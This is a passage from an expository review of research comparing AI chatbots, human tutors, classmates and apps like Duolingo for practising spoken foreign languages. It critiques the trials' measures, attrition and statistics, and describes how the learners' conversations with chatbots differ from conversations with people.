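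The chatbot group now seems to lead by 1.4 points, although the partner made no difference to anyone. For attrition alone to produce the whole 4.26-point advantage, the less committed learners would have to gain about 16 points less than the committed ones, which is a lot. Attrition therefore probably explains only part of the advantage. It could also have reduced the chatbot group's lead, if the people who gave up on the chatbot were strong speakers who found it too easy. The learners who remained in each group had almost the same average score on an earlier English test (835, 842 and 844 out of 990), which is some evidence that the groups were similar in ability but doesn't show that they were similar in motivation.

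Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that more people dropped out of the chatbot group and leave the effect on the results to future research. The usual remedy is to test everyone assigned to a group, including those who stopped practising.

### Why the ratio rises when a learner says less

Suppose a learner describes a picture with the sentence "The man is reading a book." All six words are different, so the type-token ratio is 100. A second learner says, "The man is reading a book and the woman is reading a newspaper." This answer has more information and vocabulary, but only nine of its 13 words are different, so the ratio is 69. Words such as "the" and "is" repeat more often the longer someone talks.

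The effect is large enough to matter in this trial. Take a learner whose first test contains 200 words, 100 of them different, for a ratio of 50. On the second test the learner speaks in exactly the same way but stops 30 words sooner, and only ten of the missing words would have been new:

90 / 170 × 100 ≈ 52.9

The ratio has risen by 5.9%, which is the whole advantage of the unlimited chatbot, and the learner has learned nothing.

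The paper does not report how many words people said on either test. The bias might also come from the tutored learners, who may have spoken more freely in the exam after three and a half hours of conversation with an instructor, and so lowered their ratio. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) found in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* that learners take a smaller share of the talk when practising with an AI partner than with another learner. Transcription may distort the ratio too, because a mispronounced word that the software turns into an unrelated one counts as an extra different word.

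Cheon and colleagues checked their result with a second measure, the share of words that occur exactly twice, which they describe as independent of length. The pattern was the same but less certain. The unlimited chatbot had an advantage of 17.9 points over the tutors, significant at the 10% level. Neither the chatbot with a timetable (6.8) nor the two chatbot groups together (12.5) differed significantly from the tutors. In short answers, however, this measure also depends on length. The six-word sentence about the man contains no word twice, while the 13-word sentence contains four such words. The check also uses the same transcripts, so it doesn't address attrition.

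Cheon and colleagues caution that vocabulary variety may not capture the full range of language ability, and they recommend ratings by native speakers. They also note that the trial lasted only a month, that outside influences such as conversations with friends may have affected the results, and that all the participants were Korean.

### Testing the claim that chatbots match tutors

To claim that two ways of teaching are equally good, a study needs to set in advance the largest difference that would still count as equal. For example, *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admission test. It would count the two as equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 4.09 percentage points of zero. A group without tutoring took the same tests.

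Cheon and colleagues set no such limit. The 90% interval around their combined estimate still runs from about 0.5 to 8.0, so there is no sign that the chatbots did worse on the type-token ratio with practice time held equal. The statistics are the strongest part of the claim, which is weakened by the measure, the missing participants and the adjustment for practice.

The trial also has no control group that did not practise. Four weeks is a short time to improve at speaking, especially for people who already score well. Similar results could therefore mean that neither the tutors nor the chatbot taught much.

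### The larger gain among weaker learners

Cheon and colleagues split participants at the median TOEIC score and report that weaker learners improved by 9.53% with the unlimited chatbot. In the regression, this figure (given as 9.54) is how much larger the chatbot's advantage was for weaker learners than for stronger ones. Stronger learners had an advantage of 2.1 points, so the estimated advantage for weaker learners is about 11.6 points.

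The result appears only in the group without limits, though Cheon and colleagues take it as a sign that chatbots could narrow educational gaps. Weaker learners who used the same chatbot for about the same time on a timetable had a slightly smaller advantage than stronger ones (−1.6 points, not significant). If weaker learners needed a patient machine partner, the result should have appeared in both groups. The analysis also rests on only about 145 people in six subgroups.

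The "weaker" learners were weaker only relative to the rest of the sample. The median score was around 850 out of 990, so many in the lower half were competent users of English. The finding therefore cannot be assumed to hold for beginners. Type-token ratio is also easiest to inflate for learners who say little.

In a survey after the trial, weaker learners with the unlimited chatbot also reported more engagement, such as looking up words and reusing expressions. Cheon and colleagues count this as support, but it is self-reported by people who had finished the course.

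### Trials in which people rated the speech

Other researchers have compared chatbots with human partners and had people judge the speaking. Most of these trials were smaller, and few of the human partners were tutors.

Iio, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Outcomes Between Robot-Assisted Language Learning System and Human Tutors*, used older technology, a small humanoid robot that played recorded lines from a fixed script and could not understand speech. For half an hour a day over seven days, 14 Japanese students practised with the robot and a tablet, and 12 had online lessons with tutors from a language school. On a test taken before and after the lessons, the robot group's error rate fell from 10.3% of words to 1.1%, and the tutored group's from 9.4% to 5.5%. The robot group also spoke faster. In a new situation with new vocabulary, the robot group still made fewer errors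 (1.4% against 4.3%), but its advantage in speed was no longer significant. Pronunciation showed no clear difference.

Iio and colleagues suggest that the robot drilled phrases into memory while the tutors concentrated on communicating. This is a reason to examine what learners did in a session before attributing the results to whether their partner was a robot or a human. The evidence is thin, because only one expert rated each learner, that expert came from the company that collaborated on the study, and all the students had part-time jobs at the company.

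A trial in Iran is a closer parallel to the Korean one. Hajmalek and Etedal (2026), in *The Effects of AI-Powered Chatbots vs. Synchronous CMC on Oral Proficiency*, randomly assigned 60 learners at a language institute to Pi, a free chatbot that can speak, or to video calls with their instructor. Both groups had 12 sessions of about 15 minutes over six weeks. Two experienced IELTS instructors rated the speaking tests. The chatbot group finished at 4.67 on the nine-band scale and the instructor's group at 3.89, but the difference was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.082).

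Hajmalek and Etedal adjusted for a general placement test but not for the speaking test that the learners took at the start, so some of the gap may have existed before the practice began. The size of the gap makes this likely, since it is more than three quarters of a band after three hours of practice, whereas the app users in Nguyen's study led by only half a band after 16 weeks.

*AI-Powered Chatbots for English Conversation Practice* (Aliakbari, Barzan and colleagues, 2025) has the more convincing design. The researchers grouped 60 students at Ilam University in Iran by gender, age and level, then randomly assigned them to two conditions. For 12 weeks, half practised with Elsa AI, an app that focuses on feedback about pronunciation and other aspects of speech, and half practised in pairs. Each group had 36 hours on matching topics. IELTS examiners who did not know which students had used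 the app scored the tests. Both groups improved, but the chatbot group improved more. However, the pairs had only brief training in giving feedback and, as in Nguyen's study, the app users may have spent more of the time speaking.

*Exploring the impact of AI-powered speaking tasks on EFL learners' speaking performance* (2025) also reports an improvement in IELTS speaking, in a trial that randomly assigned 64 Iranian students to an app called SmallTalk2Me or to interactive speaking tasks in their regular classes.

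The largest trial, *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026), was not randomised. It compared two groups of 190 Iranian school and university students. One group talked with ChatGPT and the other did the same tasks in pairs, for 12 hours over eight weeks. Raters who did not know which group each student was in scored them out of 20. The abstract gives average gains of 2.90 points for the ChatGPT group and 0.75 for the pairs, but the results section gives 2.35 and 0.50, which match its table of scores. Mousazadeh reports an effect size of about 1.2, calculated by dividing the difference in gains by the spread of the gains. Dividing it by the spread of the students' scores, as in the earlier worked examples, gives (2.35 − 0.50) / 2.85, or about 0.65. That is close to the usual average for chatbots against all sorts of comparison groups.

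The human partner did not clearly outperform the chatbot in any of these trials. The evidence is fairly consistent for classmates, and a teacher who wants extra speaking practice has some reason to expect at least as much from a chatbot as from pair work. The evidence for professional tutors comes from the Korean trial and two small ones. Showing that a chatbot comes within 0.3 standard deviations of a tutor in either direction would take roughly 190 learners in each group at the final test, whereas Hajmalek and Etedal had 30.

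### Fear of being judged

Cheon and colleagues propose that their result is explained by evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged badly. People who are afraid of making mistakes say less and take fewer risks, and a machine may seem less judgmental than a native speaker on the phone. Hajmalek and Etedal heard this from the ten chatbot users they interviewed. One said of speaking in class, "I was so worried about making mistakes and being judged", but could relax with Pi.

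To test the idea, Cheon and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which splits the chatbot's effect into a part that works through reduced fear and the rest. The part due to reduced fear was 1.16 points out of 4.26, or 27%. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.2 to 2.6, includes zero. The interval for the percentage runs from about −100% to 324%, so the data hardly constrain it. They call the mechanism plausible but not definitive when they present the analysis, but repeat the 27% in their conclusions without the interval.

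Another difficulty is that participants answered the questions about fear only after the trial, so those who felt they had improved may have reported less fear for that reason.

Lower anxiety and better speaking often do not occur together, as they should if reduced fear were the main cause of the gains. In *AI-generated vs teacher feedback*, Ayaz Yılmaz and Er (2026) followed 30 Turkish students who gave presentations over five weeks. Anxiety fell more with AI feedback than with teacher feedback, but both groups' speaking improved about equally. Among the 83 Chinese students in Huang and Kakham (2026), those who practised with AI spoke better than the comparison group, but their overall speaking anxiety was no different. Their anxiety was lower in pair work and presentations, but not in debates or storytelling.

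Mousazadeh found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where reduced anxiety did not significantly explain the gains from ChatGPT but increased motivation explained about 18% of them. Wang and Zou (2025), in *AI versus teachers and peers*, measured anxiety among 103 Chinese learners but reported that AI did better than teachers and classmates only on speaking, willingness to communicate and learners' sense of their own competence. Their interviewees did, however, say they felt more comfortable with AI.

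Comfort is a benefit, and it may matter most for people who would otherwise avoid speaking. None of these trials specifically recruited such people. Reduced fear could also help by getting learners to practise more, but in the Korean trial, learners with a chatbot practised half as long as those with a tutor.

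## Chatbot against human peer: how the conversation itself differs

The trials with tutors and classmates tested learners before and after practice, so they provide little information about the practice itself. A chatbot and a classmate could raise scores equally but in different ways. Conversation also exercises interactional competence, which is the ability to manage a conversation by taking turns, asking for clarification and repairing misunderstandings. Scores can miss this skill because many speaking tests don't mark it separately.

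Between October and December 2025, Scheinberg and colleagues recorded the same learners with both a chatbot and a human peer. The learners were second- and third-year students of German at two Flemish and two US universities. Recordings were complete for 78 of the 86 students. About half of the students had only Dutch as a first language, and about a third had English.

Each student played spot the difference twice, once with a classmate and once with a chatbot. The partners had different versions of a picture of a room in a haunted house, and they described theirs to each other in German until they found the differences. A ghost might have moved, or an object might have vanished. Before each conversation, the student described the scene alone, which gave the researchers a sample of the words that student already used. Forty-six students talked to the classmate first and 32 to the chatbot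 first, so that practice on the task would not favour one partner.

The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. In pilot runs, the model often described things that weren't in the pictures, so the researchers gave it written English descriptions instead. They also instructed it to speak informally, keep to one or two sentences, leave the learner time to answer and avoid excessive praise.

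### Who talks, and how much

| Average per conversation | With a classmate | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Learner's turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Learner's words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Length of a learner's turn | 7.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Learner's share of the speaking time | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Delay before the learner starts to reply | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
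| Share of the learner's turn spent in pauses | 0.15 | 0.12 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and the last three went in the same direction at all four universities. Classmates took quick turns and shared the time almost equally. With the chatbot, learners spoke a third as often, at greater length, and for a smaller part of the session, even though the chatbot was told to be brief. Scheinberg and colleagues compare the result to a monologue with support.

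Multiplying turns by words per turn gives a rough idea of how much each learner said:

66.5 × 12.1 ≈ 805 words with a classmate

22.2 × 18.0 ≈ 400 words with the chatbot

Multiplying turns by words per turn suggests that learners said half as much with the chatbot as with a classmate, but this estimate is crude. The turn counts come from all 78 learners, whereas the words per turn come only from conversations in which the learner took at least eight turns (72 with a classmate and 63 with the chatbot). Multiplying the two averages also gives too high a total if learners who take many turns keep them short. The timings suggest that this happened with classmates. Multiplying the average number of turns by their average length gives 512 seconds of speech, or 67% of the conversation, but learners actually spoke for 48% of it. For the chatbot, the same calculation gives 39%, close to the reported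 37%.

An estimate based on the share of time instead gives about 367 seconds of learner speech with a classmate and 225 seconds with the chatbot, or roughly 580 and 375 words at the average number of words per second. So learners probably said between half and two thirds as much to the chatbot. The chatbot conversations were a fifth shorter, which explains part of the gap.

This weakens the idea that chatbot users improved more than students who practised in pairs in some trials because they had more time to talk. With this chatbot they would have had less. The explanation may still hold for apps that leave most of the talking to the learner. Learners also still spoke far more often with the chatbot than they would in an ordinary class. They took about two turns a minute, as many as a whole class together took in Swain's recordings of teacher-led lessons.

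Learners' shorter pauses with the chatbot may partly reflect how the software handled silence and how the pauses were measured. Scheinberg and colleagues interpret them as a sign that learners speak more fluently when nobody competes for the turn. But the software treated 0.2 seconds of silence as a possible end of the turn, and the researchers counted only pauses of 0.3 seconds or more. A learner who stopped to search for a word could therefore lose the turn, and the hesitation would not be counted as a pause.

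### What learners reuse from their partner

Scheinberg and colleagues also had software count uptake in the transcripts, in the narrow sense of reusing the partner's words and structures.

For vocabulary, the software compared each conversation with what the learner had said before. For example, a learner might describe a room alone without using *Spinnennetz*, the German for cobweb. If the partner then mentions a *Spinnennetz* and the learner later uses the word, the software counts one adopted word and credits it to that partner. It ignored about 700 very common words from a beginners' list and the vocabulary that the researchers had covered before the task.

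The chatbot introduced about 80 new words per conversation and the classmate about 36. Learners adopted roughly seven of the chatbot's words (9%) and six of the classmate's (16%). When Scheinberg and colleagues controlled for the number of new words on offer and the amount the learner said, the chatbot's lead in words adopted disappeared. The remaining difference favoured the classmate but fell just short of statistical significance.

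Grammar came out differently. German articles and adjectives change with the gender and case of the noun, and learners find this hard. The software looked for four patterns:

- an article that agrees with its noun, as in *der Tisch* ("the table");
- the case that a preposition requires, as in *mit dem Hund* ("with the dog");
- an adjective ending, as in *großes Gemälde* ("large painting");
- a contraction, such as *im* for *in dem* ("in the").

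Scheinberg and colleagues counted uptake when a learner first used a grammatical pattern soon after the partner had used it. Since the chatbot says more per turn than a classmate, the definition of "soon" could easily favour it. They therefore tried three definitions: within the partner's last three turns, the last 15 seconds of the partner's speech, or the partner's last 15 grammatical patterns. The last definition equalises the amount of input from the chatbot and the classmate. Even then, learners reused 5.2 patterns from the chatbot and 3.2 from the classmate, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for everything else the partner and the learner had said. Scheinberg and colleagues think the chatbot's complete, regular sentences are easier to copy than a classmate's fragments and restarts.

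The advantage appeared only in short-term reuse. Over the whole conversation, learners reused 7.3 patterns from the chatbot and 5.4 from the classmate, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

The measure may also capture little grammar, because the software tied each pattern to a particular noun. A learner who heard *dem Tisch* scored a point for repeating it but none for correctly saying *dem Hund*. Repeating a phrase may be a step towards mastering German cases, but using the right ending with a new noun would be evidence of mastery. The software checked the learner's solo description for vocabulary but not for these patterns, so learners may already have known some of the phrases they reused. Learners' forms were correct about equally often with the chatbot (82%) and the classmate (80%).

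### Why the partner is not the only difference

Scheinberg and colleagues did not retest the students later, and they call immediate reuse "uptake" to distinguish it from learning. A learner may say *mit dem Hund* ten seconds after the chatbot does and get it wrong the next day.

The study also can't isolate the effect of talking to a machine, because the two conversations differed in other ways. Classmates worked from pictures, whereas the chatbot worked from an English text. Classmates met face to face or by video call and could see each other nod or take a breath before speaking, but the chatbot was only a voice in a web page. Learners may have taken longer to reply to the chatbot because of its long turns, lag in the connection or the missing visual cues. An experiment in which classmates used the same audio-only page and worked from written descriptions would separate these causes.

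Some of the results may be particular to this chatbot, since another model or stricter instructions about length could give the learner a larger share of the time. The students were mostly speakers of Dutch or English, which are closely related to German, and they did only one kind of task. Nobody corrected individual words in the automatic transcripts, and transcription errors can distort counts of what each speaker reused.

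Learners' opinions are also weak evidence, since people can enjoy a session for reasons that have little to do with the language it offers. Of the 55 learners who answered questionnaires before and after, 60% were sceptical or unsure about AI at first, and 82% agreed afterwards that it can be useful for speaking practice. Those who paused less while speaking were more satisfied, but satisfaction had no significant relation to how much they had reused from the chatbot or how much of the time they had talked.

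### When one side misunderstands

A spot-the-difference game gives both partners a reason to check that they have understood. In small talk, misunderstandings are easier to let pass, and the difference between a person and a chatbot is more visible. Waring (2026), in *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, examined 30 recordings of English learners talking to ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking to proficient speakers. Every conversation began with the same instruction, to act as a classmate the learner meets at school on Monday after the weekend.

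In one recording, ChatGPT asked which opera the learner had seen, and the learner answered *Moby Dick*. After three seconds of silence, ChatGPT called *La Bohème* a classic and added that it must have been incredible to see live. The two titles sound nothing alike, so Waring rules out a simple mishearing. In another conversation, a human partner who lost track asked "what was that?", and the learner rephrased. Waring generally found no such questions from ChatGPT, which kept the conversation moving even when this left misunderstandings unresolved.

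Requests for help could also fail. One learner did not know the word "genres" and asked ChatGPT to spell it, but ChatGPT explained and spelled "thriller" instead. Another learner stopped mid-sentence and was silent for three seconds, and ChatGPT responded that it sounded great. In a comparable moment, a human partner supplied the words the learner was looking for.

Waring chose these single cases to illustrate a pattern and did not count how often each occurred. A chatbot built for language practice can behave differently. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, counted 331 requests for clarification by their chatbot in 70 conversations, an average of almost five per conversation. So the lack of requests like "what was that?" in Waring's recordings probably has as much to do with the product and its brief instructions as with language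 models in general.

When a chatbot's reply reveals a misunderstanding, the learner can correct it by saying something like "No, I saw *Moby Dick*." Conversation analysts call this third position repair because the correction comes third, after the learner's original statement and the reply that revealed the misunderstanding (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023, *Third position repair*). *When ChatGPT gets it wrong* (2026) studies these repairs in more than twelve hours of spoken role play between ChatGPT-4 and 30 Korean learners of English at levels A2, B1 and B2.

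The learner's level is likely to matter, because third position repair requires the learner to recognise that a fluent and friendly reply has missed the point, and then find the words to contradict it. A beginner may go along with *La Bohème*, so the chatbot's errors are useful practice mainly for learners who understand enough to catch them.

Waring also found advantages for learners. In a typical lesson the teacher asks, a pupil answers and the teacher evaluates the answer, so pupils rarely start an exchange. With ChatGPT, learners proposed meeting for coffee, asked it to speak more slowly and to correct them, and spoke for several sentences at a time. They had the same opportunities with a proficient speaker, but many learners rarely get to talk with one alone.

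### What pupils who improved did differently

Learners may not take the initiative even when they have the chance. He and colleagues followed 12 pupils aged 14 and 15, at levels A2 to B1, at an international school in central China. The pupils talked to a voice chatbot about everyday topics in weekly 35-minute sessions, and took a speaking test before and after. Two English teachers labelled what each turn did, such as asking a question, agreeing, or requesting clarification. The 70 recorded sessions yielded 6,957 labels.

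In an average session, the chatbot asked about 31 questions and a pupil asked fewer than two. Chatbot questions, pupils' answers and chatbot agreement made up 78% of the sessions, which resembled friendly interviews. Undergraduates can be more active. In role plays that Huang and Fei analysed, ten students often changed the scenario or began a new task to keep the conversation going.

He and colleagues divided the pupils into the six who gained most and the six who gained least. The sessions of the first six contained more than twice as many questions from the pupil (75 against 35) but about half as many requests for clarification (45 against 83). The second result fits poorly with the interaction hypothesis, which predicts that resolving misunderstandings helps learning. He and colleagues suggest that pupils who kept asking for clarification were struggling to follow the chatbot, and a learner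 who can't understand the clarification gains little from asking for it.

The groups also differed in how errors were corrected. In 28 of the high-gain pupils' 35 sessions, compared with 15 of the low-gain pupils' 35, the chatbot asked a question, the pupil answered and the chatbot responded with a prompt, which left the pupil to fix the error. The total numbers of prompts, recasts and explicit corrections did not differ significantly, so He and colleagues conclude that the timing of a prompt matters more than the amount of feedback.

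The study can't show that questions or prompts caused the gains. A confident pupil may both ask more and improve faster, and a pupil who gives fuller answers gives the chatbot more to prompt about. The comparison of questions also treats every question as independent evidence, although only 12 pupils produced them. One inquisitive pupil could account for much of the gap between 75 and 35. He and colleagues analysed the sequences better, reshuffling whole pupils between the groups to see how often chance alone produced such a difference. They call all their findings exploratory, but a teacher could easily act on the most plausible finding by telling pupils to ask the chatbot questions.

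### A guessing game with two kinds of partner

Pituxcoosuvarn, Tanimura and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing EFL Speaking Skills with AI-Powered Word Guessing*, had 18 Japanese university students play a game in which one player describes a word without using forbidden words and the other guesses it. Each student played with a classmate, using printed cards, and with a program built on GPT-4. The program understood more of the clues than classmates did, and students needed fewer attempts to get a word across to it.

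The students also seemed far more fluent with the program, scoring 3.74 out of 5 against 1.99 with a classmate, but the conditions of the game make this gap hard to trust. With the program, students pressed a button before speaking and could plan their sentence first. Software transcribed those clues, and such software often leaves out hesitations and false starts. People transcribed the games between classmates by hand, keeping every "no, no" and "ah". A rating based on the transcripts would therefore be higher for the program even if the students had spoken identically in both games.

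The students also retold a short text before, between and after the games, which is a fairer test. Their fluency score rose by 1.00 after playing with the program and 0.64 after playing with a classmate, and their accuracy rose by 0.40 after each. The largest difference between the partners was in the complexity of the students' sentences, again in the program's favour, but it was not statistically significant. GPT-4o helped score the retellings, and some recordings were unusable, so even the direction of these differences is uncertain.

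What the students said is more informative than their scores. With a classmate, a student could describe a mountain by saying "Fuji", point at something in the room, or refer to a shared memory. About half the pairs already knew each other. The program had none of this shared background, so students described things to it explicitly and in general terms. That was probably better practice for vocabulary and explicit description, but the students who said "Fuji" were judging what their partner already knew, as people constantly do in conversation.

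The program could also be too good at guessing. It guessed "salad" from a student's clue that amounted to "this is on dressing", which surprised the student. A classmate might have looked puzzled, and the student would have had to correct the clue.

### Machine partners in speaking exams

The same differences matter to language test designers. In some exams, two candidates discuss a topic, and a candidate's mark can depend on their partner. A machine that responded to every candidate in the same way would remove that source of luck. *Human or Machine?* (2026), in *Language Testing*, compares paired discussions with a spoken chatbot and with a person as ways of assessing speaking.

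Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues (2025), in *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence*, had 75 students in Japan do role plays with human tutors and with an AI agent, and analysed 24 of the interactions in detail. Students responded to what the agent said, and both kinds of partner maintained mutual understanding, a better result than in Waring's recordings. But speakers overlapped more often with the agent, and silences between turns were more frequent. Eguchi and colleagues conclude that such role plays can bring out some of the skills that make up interactional competence, and so have potential for testing it.

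Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2024), in *Openings and closings in human-human versus human-spoken dialogue system conversations*, found that their automated partner followed the same structure in every conversation. That consistency is useful in an examiner but may be a drawback in a practice partner, because a learner who has rehearsed one way of greeting someone and saying goodbye may not know how to respond when a neighbour does it differently.

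### A complement to classmates, or poor training for conversation

Scheinberg and colleagues recommend chatbots for focused grammar practice, such as prepositions that take the dative, and classmates for practice in competing for turns, clarifying and repairing. *Can learners benefit from chatbots instead of humans?* (2024), a systematic review, similarly suggests treating chatbots as a new kind of partner instead of an imitation of a person. On this view, the slowness and one-sidedness of chatbot conversation are not defects, because learners can get fast, balanced conversation elsewhere.

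The grammar argument for chatbots is weaker than it sounds because it rests on phrases that learners repeated within seconds. A better argument for using chatbots alongside pair work is that learners speak to them in longer stretches. Pair work consists mainly of short turns, while many oral exams require candidates to speak at length. Speaking at length also forces learners to link sentences, which they don't need to do when a partner is about to speak.

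The same numbers also support a less favourable interpretation. A learner who practises mainly with a chatbot gets a third as many chances to take a turn, and rarely has to keep speaking while someone else tries to cut in. Nearly all the questions come from the chatbot, which may correctly interpret a sentence that a stranger would not understand, or give no sign when it has failed to interpret one. Such a learner could do well in an exam and still struggle to join a conversation between colleagues at lunch.

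The trials that favoured chatbots over classmates do not rule this out. In the Vietnamese study of SpeakAI, for instance, examiners scored fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar, so a learner's skill at taking turns or repairing misunderstandings could have stagnated with little effect on the result. A direct test would have learners practise with one kind of partner for several months and then talk to an unfamiliar person, with raters judging how they handled the conversation.

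Until there is convincing evidence of that kind, the second interpretation is the safer guide for a teacher with a roomful of learners. Chatbot practice should not replace pair work, which is free and gives each learner more to say. Learners with no partner face a different choice, between a slow, one-sided conversation and no conversation. Adult migrants are a harder case, because time with a chatbot may displace contact with local people. Waring thinks ChatGPT suits learners who already have a basic command of the language, and recommends teaching them to check whether it has understood and to demand more than agreement.

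Better technology may narrow the gap in turn-taking. Most spoken systems wait for the user to finish before they respond, which, as *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) explains, adds delay and misses the natural dynamics of conversation. Newer full-duplex systems, which listen while they speak, could in principle murmur "mm-hm" or give way when a learner interrupts. Obi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026) say empirical work on such systems in conversation is still at an early stage. In their own experiment, full-duplex models trained on recordings of learners' interviews played the part of the language learner.

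## Chatbot practice and conventional apps: the Duolingo studies

Many learners who have nobody to talk to already use a conventional app instead of a chatbot. Chatbot conversation is worth adding only if it teaches something that the same time on scripted exercises would not. Duolingo is a useful case because it offers both. It relied on exercises, apart from some simple chatbots in 2016, until it introduced features that run on GPT-4 in 2023. A later feature, Video Call, lets learners talk aloud with a cartoon character.

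### What the exercises teach on their own

In 2016, eight graduate students and a professor at Michigan State University tested Duolingo by using only the app to study Turkish, which none of them knew. They aimed for 34 hours because a study commissioned by Duolingo had equated that with a first university semester of Spanish (Loewen, Crowther and colleagues, 2019, *Mobile-assisted language learning*). They averaged 29 hours and then took the final exam of their university's first-semester Turkish course.

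The average score was 48%, and only one of the nine reached the pass mark of 70%. Most students who take the course score 90% or more, according to its instructor. The nine did best in writing (57%), reading (55%), and vocabulary and grammar (50%), and worst in listening (37%) and speaking (33%).

The low speaking score is unsurprising because learners mostly translated sentences, chose answers from a list and typed what they heard. The only speaking exercise was to repeat a sentence, and the phone version of the Turkish course did not include it. One participant wrote in a study journal, "I don't have to take any risks to try out the language". Krashen made a related criticism in 2014, arguing that Duolingo mainly builds conscious knowledge about a language and not the ability to use it.

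The Turkish study had only nine participants, too few to support firm conclusions. They were also unusual in that they knew a lot about language learning but had no particular wish to learn Turkish. The university students who outperformed them had spent at least twice as many hours on the language.

Smith, Jiang and Peters (2024) report more favourable results in *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge*. They recruited students at a US university who knew little Spanish and were not taking a Spanish course. The students agreed to use Duolingo for at least 15 minutes a day, five days a week, for 12 weeks. The 48 who finished averaged 27 hours on the app. They took a commercial proficiency test before and after, on which levels 1 to 3 are beginner and 4 to 6 are intermediate.

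| Skill | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4.29 | 5.71 | 1.42 |
| Writing | 1.34 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| Speaking | 1.29 | 2.53 | 1.24 |
| Listening | 3.54 | 4.19 | 0.65 |

Speaking improved almost as much as reading, but it started very low, and the average learner was still a beginner at the end. The study's statistics imply that 28 of the 43 learners with usable speaking scores moved up and the other 15 stayed at the same level. In open comments, participants asked for more real-life conversation practice.

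The study had no control group, but this matters less than usual because the students had no Spanish lessons that could explain the gains. Familiarity with the tests may explain some of the gains, since the students took the same vocabulary, grammar and sentence-repetition tests twice. Attrition is the larger problem, because 21 of the 69 students who began either left or used the app too little. The results therefore describe students who kept to a routine and received $200 for finishing.

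Research on Babbel, another conventional app, found similarly modest progress in speaking. Popiolek (2019), in *New study gives insight on effectiveness of language learning apps*, reports that 54 of 85 students finished 12 weeks of Spanish on Babbel, and 59% of those 54 rose at least one step on a standard speaking scale. But Kim, Payant and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Duolingo, Classroom instruction, and Classroom + Duolingo instruction*, point out that 12 of the Babbel learners had only gone from no functional ability to isolated words and memorised phrases.

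### Duolingo against a class

*The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation* (González-Fernández and de la Viña, 2025) followed 337 Spanish-speaking adults learning English at about level A2. For 16 weeks, 221 of them used Duolingo and 116 attended classes at a public language school in Spain. The learners had chosen their own method, so the groups differed from the start. About 38% of each group dropped out, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

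| Test (average % score) | Class before | Class after | Gain | Duolingo before | Duolingo after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 63.8 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Grammar | 34.8 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Recognising words | 54.7 | 63.2 | 8.5 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 7.6 |
| Producing words | 23.6 | 31.1 | 7.5 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 6.7 |

González-Fernández and de la Viña conclude that Duolingo was better for grammar and recognising words, classes were better for listening, and the two were equal for producing words. The class gained slightly more than the Duolingo group in recognising words, but the result reversed after a statistical adjustment that compares learners with the same starting score.

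Duolingo users had a much higher average on word recognition than the class, so a Duolingo user who began at 60% was weak for that group and may have had a bad day, while a class member with the same score was above average for the class and may have had a good one. On a second test, each tends to drift back towards their own group's average. The adjustment for starting scores can therefore make a lead that Duolingo users already had look like an effect of the app. Raw gains are also an imperfect guide, because points are harder to add near the top of a test. The safest reading is that the two groups improved about equally, with differences of a point or two out of 100.

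Duolingo users reported studying for about two and a half hours a week, and class members reported four to five, including lessons. Similar gains in roughly half the time would be an advantage for the app, but the times are self-reported because technical problems made Duolingo's usage records unreliable. The study also did not test speaking.

Kim and colleagues compared 183 beginners of French in the United States over a semester: 58 in university classes, 65 using Duolingo, and 60 doing both. In one test, learners heard one side of a conversation and had to answer aloud or ask a suitable question. All three groups improved on this test, by 2.4 to 3.2 points out of 14, with no significant differences between them. The groups differed on only one measure, choosing between *tu* and *vous*, the informal and formal words for "you". Learners who combined both methods gained about two points more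 out of 16, but they had started lower and finished at a similar level.

Kim and colleagues describe Duolingo and classroom teaching as equivalent for beginners' oral production, but a non-significant difference can't establish equivalence. They counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, to avoid false positives from running many tests. With about 60 learners in each group, two groups' gains would have to differ by roughly half a standard deviation to meet that threshold.

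The Duolingo group was also much older than the university groups, with an average age of 42 against about 20, and most of its members already had a degree. Of the 134 Duolingo users who completed the study, the analysis included only the 65 who had used the app for 27 to 63 hours. The study therefore shows that steady, well-educated adult users can keep pace with first-semester students, but it gives little idea of how people who download the app do in general.

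Learners with equal test scores can also differ in conversation. Loewen and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Gillian Lord in which beginners using the app Rosetta Stone matched a university Spanish class on standardised tests but, in an oral interview, switched to English more often when they got stuck. Conversation with a chatbot might close this kind of gap.

### What Duolingo's conversation studies measured

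Duolingo funded the study by González-Fernández and de la Viña. In the University of Sheffield's *The power of language apps in a multilingual world*, González-Fernández explains that the company invested in listening practice partly because of the study's listening result. The additions included short radio-style episodes and video calls with a character called Lily.

The most detailed study of Duolingo's AI conversation features, *Mobile language app learners’ self-efficacy increases after using generative AI* (2025), covers two older ones. In Roleplay, learners write or speak with a character whose replies come from GPT-4, in scenes such as taking a taxi to the airport. Explain My Answer tells them why an answer was right or wrong. Kittredge, Hopman and colleagues asked 385 learners of French or Spanish to use both features for a month, including 153 who already paid for them and 232 new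 users who received free access.

The study measured self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to do a particular task, and did not test language ability. Learners answered the same questionnaire before and after the month. Among the new users, confidence rose significantly on six of the seven statements the researchers analysed, including one about speaking but not the one about understanding speech. Among existing subscribers, it rose significantly on only one, feeling prepared for real-life situations.

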